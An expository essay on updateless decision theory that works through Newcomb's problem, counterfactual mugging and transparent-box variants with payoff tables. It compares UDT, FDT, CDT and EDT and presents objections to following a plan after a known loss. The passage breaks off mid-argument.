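# Updateless decision theory and rewards for past actions

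## When a plan made in advance and a later choice disagree

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure what will follow from its choice. Wei Dai, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, first set out one position in the field, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. Under UDT, an agent should work out which plan looked best before it learned anything and then carry out that plan, even when it can see that doing so will cost money and bring nothing back. The theory is motivated by cases in which the best plan made in advance calls for a different act from the one that looks best when the time comes to choose.

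### Plans and acts on a coin toss

A friend offers Ann a bet on the toss of a fair coin. She wins $30 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Ann's *prior*, the probabilities she holds before making any observation, is 0.5 for each side. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defines the *expected utility* of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, accepting the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. Declining has an expected utility of zero, so Ann should accept.

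Now suppose the friend tosses the coin and shows it to Ann before she answers. If she sees tails, she replaces her prior with probabilities conditional on what she has seen, which is called *updating*. Tails now has probability 1, so she would lose $20 by accepting.

Ann could also have chosen beforehand a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. With two possible observations and two possible answers, she has four policies. The last column gives the *prior value* of each, which is its expected utility computed with the prior.

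| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | +$30 | −$20 | $5 |
| Accept only after heads | +$30 | $0 | $15 |
| Accept only after tails | $0 | −$20 | −$10 |
| Never accept | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is to accept only after heads, and Ann would do the same if she made no plan and updated when she saw the coin. The two agree because the prior value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation, and in this bet each term depends only on what Ann does after that observation. She can therefore maximize the sum by picking the best act for heads and the best act for tails separately. This argument fails if her winnings after heads depend on what she would do after tails.

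### Newcomb's problem

Under two older theories, an agent should choose an act based on what it now knows. In causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act whose causal effects have the best expected value. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the best expected value conditional on its doing that act. The two theories rarely disagree about everyday choices. The standard case in which they do is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

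An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let *p* be its probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets *p* at 1%, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000. The difference is the same for any *p*, so the agent takes both boxes.

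An agent who follows EDT treats the act as evidence about the prediction, so the probability varies with the act. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is worth about $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $1,000. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. One-boxing then yields 0.75 × 1,000,000 = $750,000 in expectation, and two-boxing yields 0.25 × 1,001,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = $251,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

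Carlsmith would take one box, but he gives a strong argument for taking both. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to end up richer would advise taking both, whatever the box contained. One-boxers answer that they are the ones who get the million. According to Weirich, causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. A person who expects to face it may do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but the act of one-boxing may still be irrational when the time comes. Carlsmith reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% of philosophers chose two-boxing, 21% chose one-boxing and 47% chose "other".

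The causal theorists' reply evaluates a plan separately from an act. Before the predictor makes its forecast, an agent who follows CDT would commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would cause the million to be in the box. After the forecast, the same agent takes both boxes. How early the agent must commit depends on how the predictor works. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, an agent following CDT would see no causal benefit in committing at any later time.

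An agent who follows EDT has no such conflict here, because EDT favours one-boxing both before and after the forecast. But conflicts between plan and act are not peculiar to CDT, as the next case shows.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an honest and extremely reliable predictor, Omega, who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of this arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

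Seen from before the toss, the sum is short. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets nothing on either side of the coin. An agent whose policy is to pay can expect

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. But unlike in Ann's bet, whether the agent gets the $10,000 on heads depends on what it does on tails. So choosing the best act for each observation separately does not produce the best policy here.

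An agent that follows either of the older theories, CDT or EDT, will refuse to pay once it has seen tails. Under CDT, it refuses because handing over the money has no good effects. Under EDT, paying would be excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment, but that prediction matters only if the coin came up heads, and the agent knows that it did not. Nesov also rules out two other obvious reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build. The coin is deterministic, so there is no large share of quantum branches in which the agent collects the prize.

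In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer receives the million personally, whereas in counterfactual mugging the payer only loses, and the benefit goes to another possible self, the one who would have seen heads. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes this as the difference between an "all-upside" and a "mixed-upside" case. The difference matters a good deal to people's intuitions, and someone can comfortably accept one-boxing but still balk at giving Omega the $100.

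The point at which the agent's preference changes depends on the theory it follows. LessWrong's reference page on updateless decision theory supposes that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and simulating it. Before the scan, an agent who follows CDT would commit to paying, because the commitment would shape the simulation. After the scan it would refuse to commit, even if nobody had yet seen the coin. An agent who follows EDT would still commit at that stage, provided it regards its own decision as correlated with the simulation's, but it too would refuse to pay once it saw tails. All of this assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is itself the simulation.

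The problem does not need a superhuman predictor. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob, who then assigns a probability *p* to its being high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob knows how she tends to play. If she shows a low card, *p* drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, and every high card will cost her a full dollar, for an average loss of 50 cents a round. If she hides every card, *p* stays at 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each round. So before drawing, she does better to plan on hiding every card, even though she would do better to show a low card once she holds it. Garrabrant prefers this version because counterfactual mugging can feel like a trick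 played on the agent, whereas Alice brings the problem on herself by wanting to keep a secret.

### Dynamic inconsistency

A *dynamic inconsistency* occurs when the plan an agent prefers in advance conflicts with the act it prefers when the time comes. LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory gives a test for this, which is whether an agent with an early chance to commit would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

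Counterfactual mugging is awkward because the agent planned for both heads and tails, yet after tails it no longer wants to do what its plan prescribes. This is different from merely acting differently on different days. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who does not want to swim on Tuesday and goes swimming on Wednesday. There is no contradiction, because the wish was only about Tuesday. There is also no conflict when an agent responds to news as it planned to, as Ann does when she declines the bet after tails.

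Economists and psychologists know dynamic inconsistency mostly from a different source, the way people discount the future. Delaney (2019) illustrates it with two questions. Offered €10 today or €11 tomorrow, most people take the €10. Offered €10 in a year or €11 in a year and a day, most are willing to wait the extra day. But in a year, the second choice will be the same as the first. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the pattern as two crossing curves. The agent values the larger, later reward more while both are far off, but comes to value the smaller one more as its date approaches.

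*Hyperbolic discounting* is a common model of this behaviour. In a simple form, a reward's value is its size divided by the delay in weeks. When $100 is 52 weeks away, its value is about 1.9, and the value of $200 a week later is about 3.8, so the agent plans to wait for the $200. When the $100 is half a week away, the values are 200 and about 133, so the agent takes the $100. Under exponential discounting, the agent's preference never flips. If each week of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the later $200 is worth 1.8 times as much as the earlier $100 at every distance.

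No such repair will help with counterfactual mugging. The discounter knows from the start what is on offer and when. It learns nothing new, but how much it cares about each reward changes as the dates draw near. The agent facing Omega values a dollar just as much after the toss as before, but it has learned how the coin landed, and it handles that information by the standard rule. One can criticize the discounter for having unstable tastes or being short-sighted. It is much less clear what the agent who refuses Omega has done wrong, or whether it has done anything wrong.

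### Where the proposal came from, and what it leaves open

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov published his case on 19 March 2009 and Dai published his proposal on 13 August 2009. Dai had circulated an early form of the idea on a mailing list in 2006. In his August post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he describes an algorithm that never explicitly updates on its observations and applies it first to counterfactual mugging. The name came later. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains that these agents are called "updateless" because they pick a policy before they update on their observations. In the terms introduced above, UDT is the view that an agent should do what the policy with the highest prior value prescribes for its observation, which after tails means giving Omega the $100.

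Academic philosophers were debating a related problem in the same years. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had presented cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster if they cannot bind their later selves to a plan. They held that this does not count against the theory, as long as the disaster befalls only such agents. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that philosophers should probably reject it. Nesov's agent cannot bind itself either, because it hears of the game too late to commit to anything.

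Nesov remarks that if the agent had known in time, it could have signed a contract with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega the $100. After tails, it would then lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so an agent following CDT or EDT would pay without any change of theory. A *transfer* is a payment or penalty that someone adds to a decision problem to change what the agent chooses. The contract would get Omega paid, but it would not show that an agent without a contract ought to pay. The remaining questions are whether a plan that was best in advance should bind an agent who now sees that following it is a loss, and whether transfers can make the plan bind an agent who would otherwise drop it.

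## How to compute an updateless choice

We need to work out which plan looked best in advance before asking whether an agent ought to follow it. In small problems, the calculation fits in a table like the one for Ann's bet and always has the same six steps.

1. List the possible worlds, meaning the ways things could stand that do not depend on the agent's choice.
2. Weight each world by its prior probability.
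3. List the policies open to the agent.
4. For each policy, work out what the agent would get in each world by following it, and average these payoffs using the weights from step 2. The result is the policy's prior value.
5. Pick the policy with the highest prior value.
6. Look up the act which that policy assigns to the observation the agent has actually made, and do it.

An updateless agent uses its observation only at step 6. An agent who updates uses it at step 2 to rule out every world that conflicts with it, then looks for the best act in the worlds that remain. Waiting until step 6 means comparing many more options. With two acts and ten possible observations, the updateless agent has to compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, while the updating agent compares only two acts.

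### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full. The agent now sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to take both.

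In step 1, the possible worlds are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor makes a mistake", because the agent has no influence over which of these happens. Whether the second box is full or empty depends on the agent's policy, so it doesn't belong in the list. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ordinary Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the predictor's accuracy as a separate chance event. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

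| Policy | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box always | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes always | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, an agent who sees a full box leaves the $1,000. If the second box is empty, the agent takes the $1,000, because the prediction was only about what it would do on seeing a full one. Taking the $1,000 in that case adds $10 to the prior value.

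*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the same two main figures. An agent following CDT or EDT can expect $11,000, but would expect $990,010 if it could bind itself in advance. It takes both boxes because, once it sees the full box, it is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. EDT gives a reason to one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but not here, because the agent can already see what the predictor did, so its choice provides no further evidence about it.

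Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether it will pay, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. An agent whose policy is to pay can expect 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990. An agent whose policy is to refuse can expect 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000. Both numbers are $1,001,000 below the corresponding ones in the table, so the gap between the policies is the same $979,010. Many people would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from the wording, since one story emphasizes money left in a box and the other emphasizes death in the desert and a debt to one's rescuer.

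The exact wording of the predictor's rule also matters. In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box, and the rule doesn't mention what the agent sees. An agent could then adopt the policy of one-boxing only when the box is empty, which would make every prediction about it false. MacDermott and colleagues note that Meacham avoids this by ruling out such policies. They instead make the prediction depend on the agent's policy, not its act. For example, the predictor can predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and no policy can force that prediction to be false. *Embedded Agency* points out that a predictor who reveals its predictions can steer an agent by choosing which consistent prediction to reveal, but that the agent's choice of policy determines which predictions are consistent.

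A policy can also assign probabilities to acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an implemented agent that faces the ordinary, opaque version of Newcomb's problem and chooses a probability *p* of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 0.5 the prediction is a coin toss whatever *p* is, and at α = 1 it equals *p*. With the usual sums of money, the prior value of the policy is

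1,000,000 × [*p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1,000 × (1 − *p*).

Raising *p* increases this total whenever α is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for one-boxing under EDT. Because the total is linear in *p*, mixing is never better than the best of always one-boxing and always two-boxing, and exactly at the threshold all values of *p* give the same total. In the experiment, which used a transparent box holding $1, the agent consistently found the best policy at different levels of accuracy. It had full information about the rewards, so the result shows that a program can do the calculation, but not that an agent would discover the structure of the problem by itself.

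### A card game with an ordinary opponent

These predictors are better at their job than any person is likely to be, but the high/low card game in *Embedded Agency* needs only an ordinary opponent. Alice loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is Bob's probability that her card is high, and Bob has money at stake too. He loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. If he thinks the real chance of a high card is *q*, his expected loss is

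*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so Bob does best by stating his honest belief. Alice can therefore work out what he will say under each of her four policies.

| Alice's policy | Loss on a high card | Loss on a low card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide every card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only low cards | $1 | $0 | 50¢ |
| Show only high cards | $1 | $0 | 50¢ |
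| Show every card | $1 | $0 | 50¢ |

Every policy except hiding both cards costs the same, because under each of them Bob ends up knowing which card she has.

Once Alice holds a low card, she does better by showing it, whatever Bob expects. Hiding it would cost her 25 cents if he expects her to hide everything, and a dollar if he expects her to show low cards. But if Bob knows that she reasons this way, she is playing the policy in the second row.

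Alice would still lose more on average by showing low cards occasionally than by hiding every card. If she shows half of the low cards and hides every high card, a hidden card is high with probability 2/3, and her average loss is about 33 cents. Before the draw, Bob's stated probability averages 0.5 under any policy, because he starts from even odds and reasons correctly. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so Alice's expected loss is 0.25 plus the variance of Bob's belief. Anything that helps Bob tell the cards apart increases that variance, which is zero when she hides every card.

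Demski and Garrabrant specify that Alice plays only once, so she is not protecting a reputation for later rounds, and that Bob sits in the next room, where he cannot read her face. She hides the low card because the policy of hiding would also conceal a high card if she had drawn one.

### Dai's first version

Dai presented his theory as a design for an algorithm. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S. The algorithm receives an input X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns its decision as an output string Y.

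The possible worlds are computer programs, and some of them contain the algorithm S. To evaluate an output, Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some alternative, Z. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and one can trace what that program does next. The choice of Y also indirectly affects a program that never calls S but uses different code that always gives the same output. In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the branch in which Omega asks for money calls S directly, while the other branch calls a prediction routine that examines S.

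To choose, S needs a list of programs it cares about, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function over their *execution histories*, which are records of what happens when they run. It also needs what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". For each possible output, the subroutine assigns a probability to each combination of histories. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai did not say how the subroutine would work, and he described handling mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

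In this design, the prior is part of the utility function, which covers all the programs at once. Dai notes that if the algorithm's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, one can split those preferences into a probability for each program and a utility function for each program's history. For counterfactual mugging, this gives half the utility of one branch plus half the utility of the other, which is the same prior value as in the earlier calculation.

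S never updates on X. Some programs may never call S with input X or run anything that depends on its output for X. These programs contribute the same amount to the total whichever output S chooses, so S can ignore them. It doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and scale up the others to add to 1.

Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls one at a time, the algorithm receives the colours so far and states a probability *q* that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white. Suppose the first ball was red. Half of all the possible orders begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red as well. In the other half, which begin with white, nothing ever calls S with the input "red". The only part of the expected score that depends on the answer is therefore

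½ × [4/9 × log₂ *q* + 5/9 × log₂(1 − *q*)].

This is greatest at *q* = 4/9, the same probability an ordinary Bayesian would give. The Bayesian first divides by the ½, but dividing by a constant does not move the maximum. In Dai's sample run, the predictions start at 0.5, fall to 0.444 after one red ball and 0.375 after two, and reach zero once all five red balls have been drawn.

In the urn case, as in Ann's bet, each observation can be handled separately, so Dai's procedure and updating lead to the same choice. But in counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction routine links the two branches, so S must take both into account.

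### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai's first version evaluates outputs for one input at a time. He assumed this would lead to the best policy overall, but in 2010 he found a case where it seemed to fail.

Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and has to choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose the same option, neither gets anything. A person designing the agent in advance could simply have copy 1 choose A and copy 2 choose B.

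Suppose copy 1 runs the first version. To work out what would follow if S returned A on input 1, it needs to know what S would then return on input 2. If it assumes the other copy will make the same choice, A and B both lead to nothing. If it assumes the other copy will make the opposite choice, A and B both lead to $10, and having no reason to prefer either, it picks A. But copy 2 reasons the same way about its own input and also picks A, so they get nothing.

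In the 2010 correction, UDT 1.1, the algorithm first searches over complete mappings from inputs to outputs, without using its own input. Of the four mappings here, two assign both copies the same option and are worth nothing, while the two that assign different options are equally good. Both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same mapping, and each then looks up its own number in it. This depends on the copies having the same code and preferences, because agents with different code might search or break the tie differently.

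There was some dispute over whether the case shows a fault in the first version. Dai left the mathematical intuition unspecified, so one could supply an intuition that A earns $10 on input 1 and nothing on input 2, and that B earns nothing on input 1 and $10 on input 2. An agent with that intuition would get the money without searching over policies. The reply was that this builds the answer into the intuition. Both points are fair. Some agents of the first kind do succeed, but they depend on someone choosing a suitable intuition, whereas a search over policies finds a good arrangement without that help.

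LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a case that needs no tie-breaking. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. An agent that searches over policies finds that it does best by taking the $20 whichever side it sees. An agent using the first version may take the $10, depending on its prior. Suppose it treats the simulation's choice as independent of its own and thinks the simulation will choose $10 with probability 0.8. Then choosing $10 is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 and choosing $20 is worth 0.2 × $20 = $4, so the agent makes the worse choice because it expects the simulation to make it too.

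McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions in standard notation. For the corrected version, the expected utility of a policy is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*), summed over every *E* in **E**.

Here *f* is a policy, a function from inputs to outputs. *E* is a sequence of execution histories, one for each program on the algorithm's list, and describes one way that everything the algorithm cares about could turn out. **E** is the set of all such sequences. U(*E*) is the utility of that outcome. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would produce the histories in *E* if the algorithm implemented *f*. For each *f*, these probabilities add up to 1.

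The algorithm computes EU(*f*) for each policy *f* it might be implementing and finds the best one, *f*\*. When it receives an input X, it returns *f*\*(X). McAllister observes that if the algorithm stores *f*\*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. In the formula for the first version, M takes an input X, an output Y and the sequence *E* as arguments, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for each input.

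In the example of the two copies, one program runs both of them, and U(*E*) is the total number of dollars they receive. If *f* assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2, then M gives probability 1 to the history in which each gets $10, and EU(*f*) is 20. If *f* assigns A to both, M gives probability 1 to the history in which they get nothing, and EU(*f*) is 0.

The post *SUDT* offers a toy theory for modelling simple problems in which an agent must choose what to do while unsure which of several copies or observers it is. Even the approach above is more complicated than these problems require. The post does not claim that its toy theory replaces the full one.

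### Which kind of dependence counts

In step 4, the agent works out what it would get by following a policy. There is more than one way to do this, and CDT and EDT differ even for single acts. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), EDT maximizes E(U | A = *a*), the average utility of agents who actually do *a*. CDT maximizes E(U(*a*)), the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*. Sjölander adds that each agent has to use its own model of these averages, and its model may be wrong.

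His running example is the smoking lesion problem. A lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, so smoking and cancer are correlated. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking does no harm and is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. Under CDT the agent smokes, because smoking adds $1,000 without changing the risk of cancer. Under EDT it treats the wish to smoke as evidence that it has the lesion. If deciding to smoke raised its probability of having the lesion by even 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.002 × 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $1,960, which is more than the $1,000 gain, so it would not smoke.

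Dependence can also be logical, which matters when two agents run the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither choice causes the other, so under CDT each defects and gets $1,000. But the twins reason in the same way, so if one's reasoning leads her to cooperate, the other's does too. An agent who counts her twin's cooperation as a consequence of her own decision will cooperate.

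### Why choosing a policy is not enough

MacDermott and colleagues represent these distinctions in a single kind of diagram. In a *causal graph*, arrows run from causes to effects. Their *mechanised* graphs add a node above each ordinary variable to represent the rule that determines it. The node above the agent's decision is its policy. In the transparent-box problem, arrows lead from the policy to the agent's act and, through the predictor's rule, to the prediction. The prediction affects the payoff directly, because it determines what is in the box. It also affects the act, because the agent sees the box before choosing.

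The next step is to decide which node in the diagram the agent should choose, and whether it should hold the observation fixed while choosing. The policy lies upstream of the prediction, so an agent that compares policies can take the prediction into account, but only if it doesn't also condition on seeing a full box. If it does, the prediction can no longer vary with the policy, and the policy can affect the payoff only through the act.

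The arithmetic makes the problem plain. To get the expected payoff of a policy given a full box, the agent takes the part of the policy's prior value that comes from worlds with a full box, and divides it by the probability that the box is full. For one-boxing on a full box, this gives

(0.99 × 1,000,000) ÷ 0.99 = $1,000,000.

For two-boxing on a full box, it gives

(0.01 × 1,001,000) ÷ 0.01 = $1,001,000.

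The one-boxing policy is good because it makes a full box 99 times as likely, and the division cancels that advantage. The agent therefore takes both boxes, as it would if it compared acts. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct any reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observation would choose differently by comparing policies instead of acts. They therefore prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection", which is the name *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses for the same idea.

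An agent that ignores its observation but still compares single acts can also choose badly. Ann would value accepting her bet at $5 and declining it at nothing, so she would accept even after seeing tails. To get the policy worth $15, she has to use her prior to compare rules that make her choice depend on the coin.

MacDermott and colleagues obtain six theories, because a theory can be updateful or updateless and can use evidential, causal or logical dependence. An updateful agent chooses an act and conditions on its observation, while an updateless agent chooses a policy without conditioning on its observation. MacDermott and colleagues treat logical dependence as causation in a graph where changing a procedure changes every instance of it, and they call the theories that use it functional.

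| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent-boxes column, the answer depends only on whether the theory is updateless. Updating makes no difference in the twins column, because neither twin observes anything before choosing. Updateless CDT leads to defection there because physically changing one twin's policy would not change the other's.

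Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder case for updateless CDT in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A blackmailer uses a copy of an agent's original source code to predict whether the agent would give in. He then decides whether to release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will leave the agent alone if he predicts that it would refuse. An agent following updateless CDT still pays, because changing its policy later cannot cause a change in a copy that already exists. To refuse, the agent would need to recognize that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

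Evidential dependence causes less trouble when an agent does not update than when it does. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts how the agent would respond to a demand for $100 million. She sends the demand if there is no scandal and she expects the agent to pay, or if there is a scandal and she expects it to refuse. The demand comes with an explanation of this procedure. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and $100 million is less than the $150 million a scandal would cost.

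The comparison is very different before any message arrives. An agent whose policy is to pay loses $100 million if there is no scandal and $150 million if there is one, for an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses $150 million if there is a scandal and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. The agent's policy is not evidence about the scandal until the message connects the two. An agent following updateless EDT would therefore refuse, as would an agent following ordinary CDT.

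### Where functional decision theory fits

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if it set the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT as an answer to counterexamples against both CDT and EDT. In MacDermott and colleagues' classification, FDT combines updatelessness with logical dependence.

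The formulas in *Functional Decision Theory* show where the updatelessness comes in. Let *x* be what the agent has observed and V the value of the outcome. Under CDT, the agent picks the act *a* that maximizes

E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*).

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the act to *a* and changes only what lies causally downstream of it. The observation stands beside it as a condition. Under FDT, leaving out the symbols for the agent's model of the world, the agent maximizes

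E(V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)).

Here the agent chooses the output of its procedure on input *x*, so *x* identifies the output being chosen and is no longer a condition. A new observation changes the input for which the agent is choosing an output, but it does not remove any worlds from the calculation. This is why an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it sees that the other box is full. It compares the whole situation in which its procedure returns "one box" on that input with the whole situation in which it returns "both".

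In this form, FDT resembles Dai's first version. It sets the output for only one input, so it doesn't specify what the procedure returns on other inputs, and it also has trouble with the two numbered copies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formulation that compares whole policies, but that the difference doesn't affect any case in their paper. MacDermott and colleagues use that formulation when they classify FDT.

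It is less clear where UDT belongs on the scale from evidential to logical dependence. LessWrong places it on the evidential side and quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs for this purpose. Dai prefers to condition on a statement about the algorithm's output, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. MacDermott and colleagues agree that Dai intended an evidential theory, but they think his idea of dependence is the same as FDT's and prefer to classify it as logical. They point to the smoking lesion, on which UDT seems to disagree with updateless EDT. They find UDT and FDT hard to compare because neither has a complete formal definition.

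The classification matters in practice because the theories require different information. Applying updateless EDT requires knowing only how policies and outcomes are correlated, which one could in principle learn by observing similar agents. Updateless CDT also requires knowing what would happen if someone assigned policies to agents at random. Barnett (2018) proposes a theory of this causal kind, policy-based causal decision theory, in which the agent declines to condition on observations made at certain times. FDT requires a graph of logical dependence, and nobody yet knows how to construct one from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to recommend different choices only in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers regard as poorly defined.

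## Whether to follow the plan once the loss is certain

Critics of UDT agree that, before the toss, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 more in expectation than refusing. But they deny that this gives an agent who has seen tails any reason to hand over $100.

### The known loss

The simplest objection has three premises.

1. The agent knows that the coin landed tails.
2. After tails, paying costs the agent $100 and benefits nobody who exists.
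3. An agent has no reason to accept a loss that benefits nobody who exists.

If all three are true, the agent has no reason to pay. Pointing out that an agent who refuses would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads doesn't answer the objector, who agrees but replies that it landed tails.

Appeals to winning don't help much either. One-boxers often argue that a rational agent doesn't have to follow any particular ritual of reasoning, and can simply take the one box and get rich. An agent facing Omega can argue in the same way that it can simply keep its money. And while an agent in Newcomb's problem will probably get the million if it acts as though it had committed itself to one-boxing, an agent that has seen the coin land tails is $100 better off if it acts as though it had made no commitment.

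Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, grants that an agent with time to think ahead would modify itself to pay, because the change would be profitable. But if the agent first hears of the game when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails, it has no profit motive for paying. It was lucky to learn the result before binding itself, and Armstrong sees no reason to undo that luck. In his variant, Omega replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent could commit itself to paying before it works out the product, but Armstrong thinks it should obviously do the multiplication first.

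He then considers a case in which the agent could not have committed early enough. Omega tells an agent that someone with radically different values had an even chance of being born in its place, and proposes that the agent serve those values too. The two might both have gained from such a deal if they had negotiated before either existed. But an agent that exists has had nothing to gain from it since the first moment of its life, and Armstrong compares the offer to insurance sold too late.

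### Committing early and choosing what to build

Defenders of paying usually answer with the precommitment argument. They say an agent that knew about the game before the toss would commit to paying. Since then its preferences have not changed, and it has learned only which of two foreseen results occurred, so it has no reason to drop the plan. One reply is that the agent in Nesov's case never made a plan, so defenders have to explain why a commitment it would have made should count as one it made.

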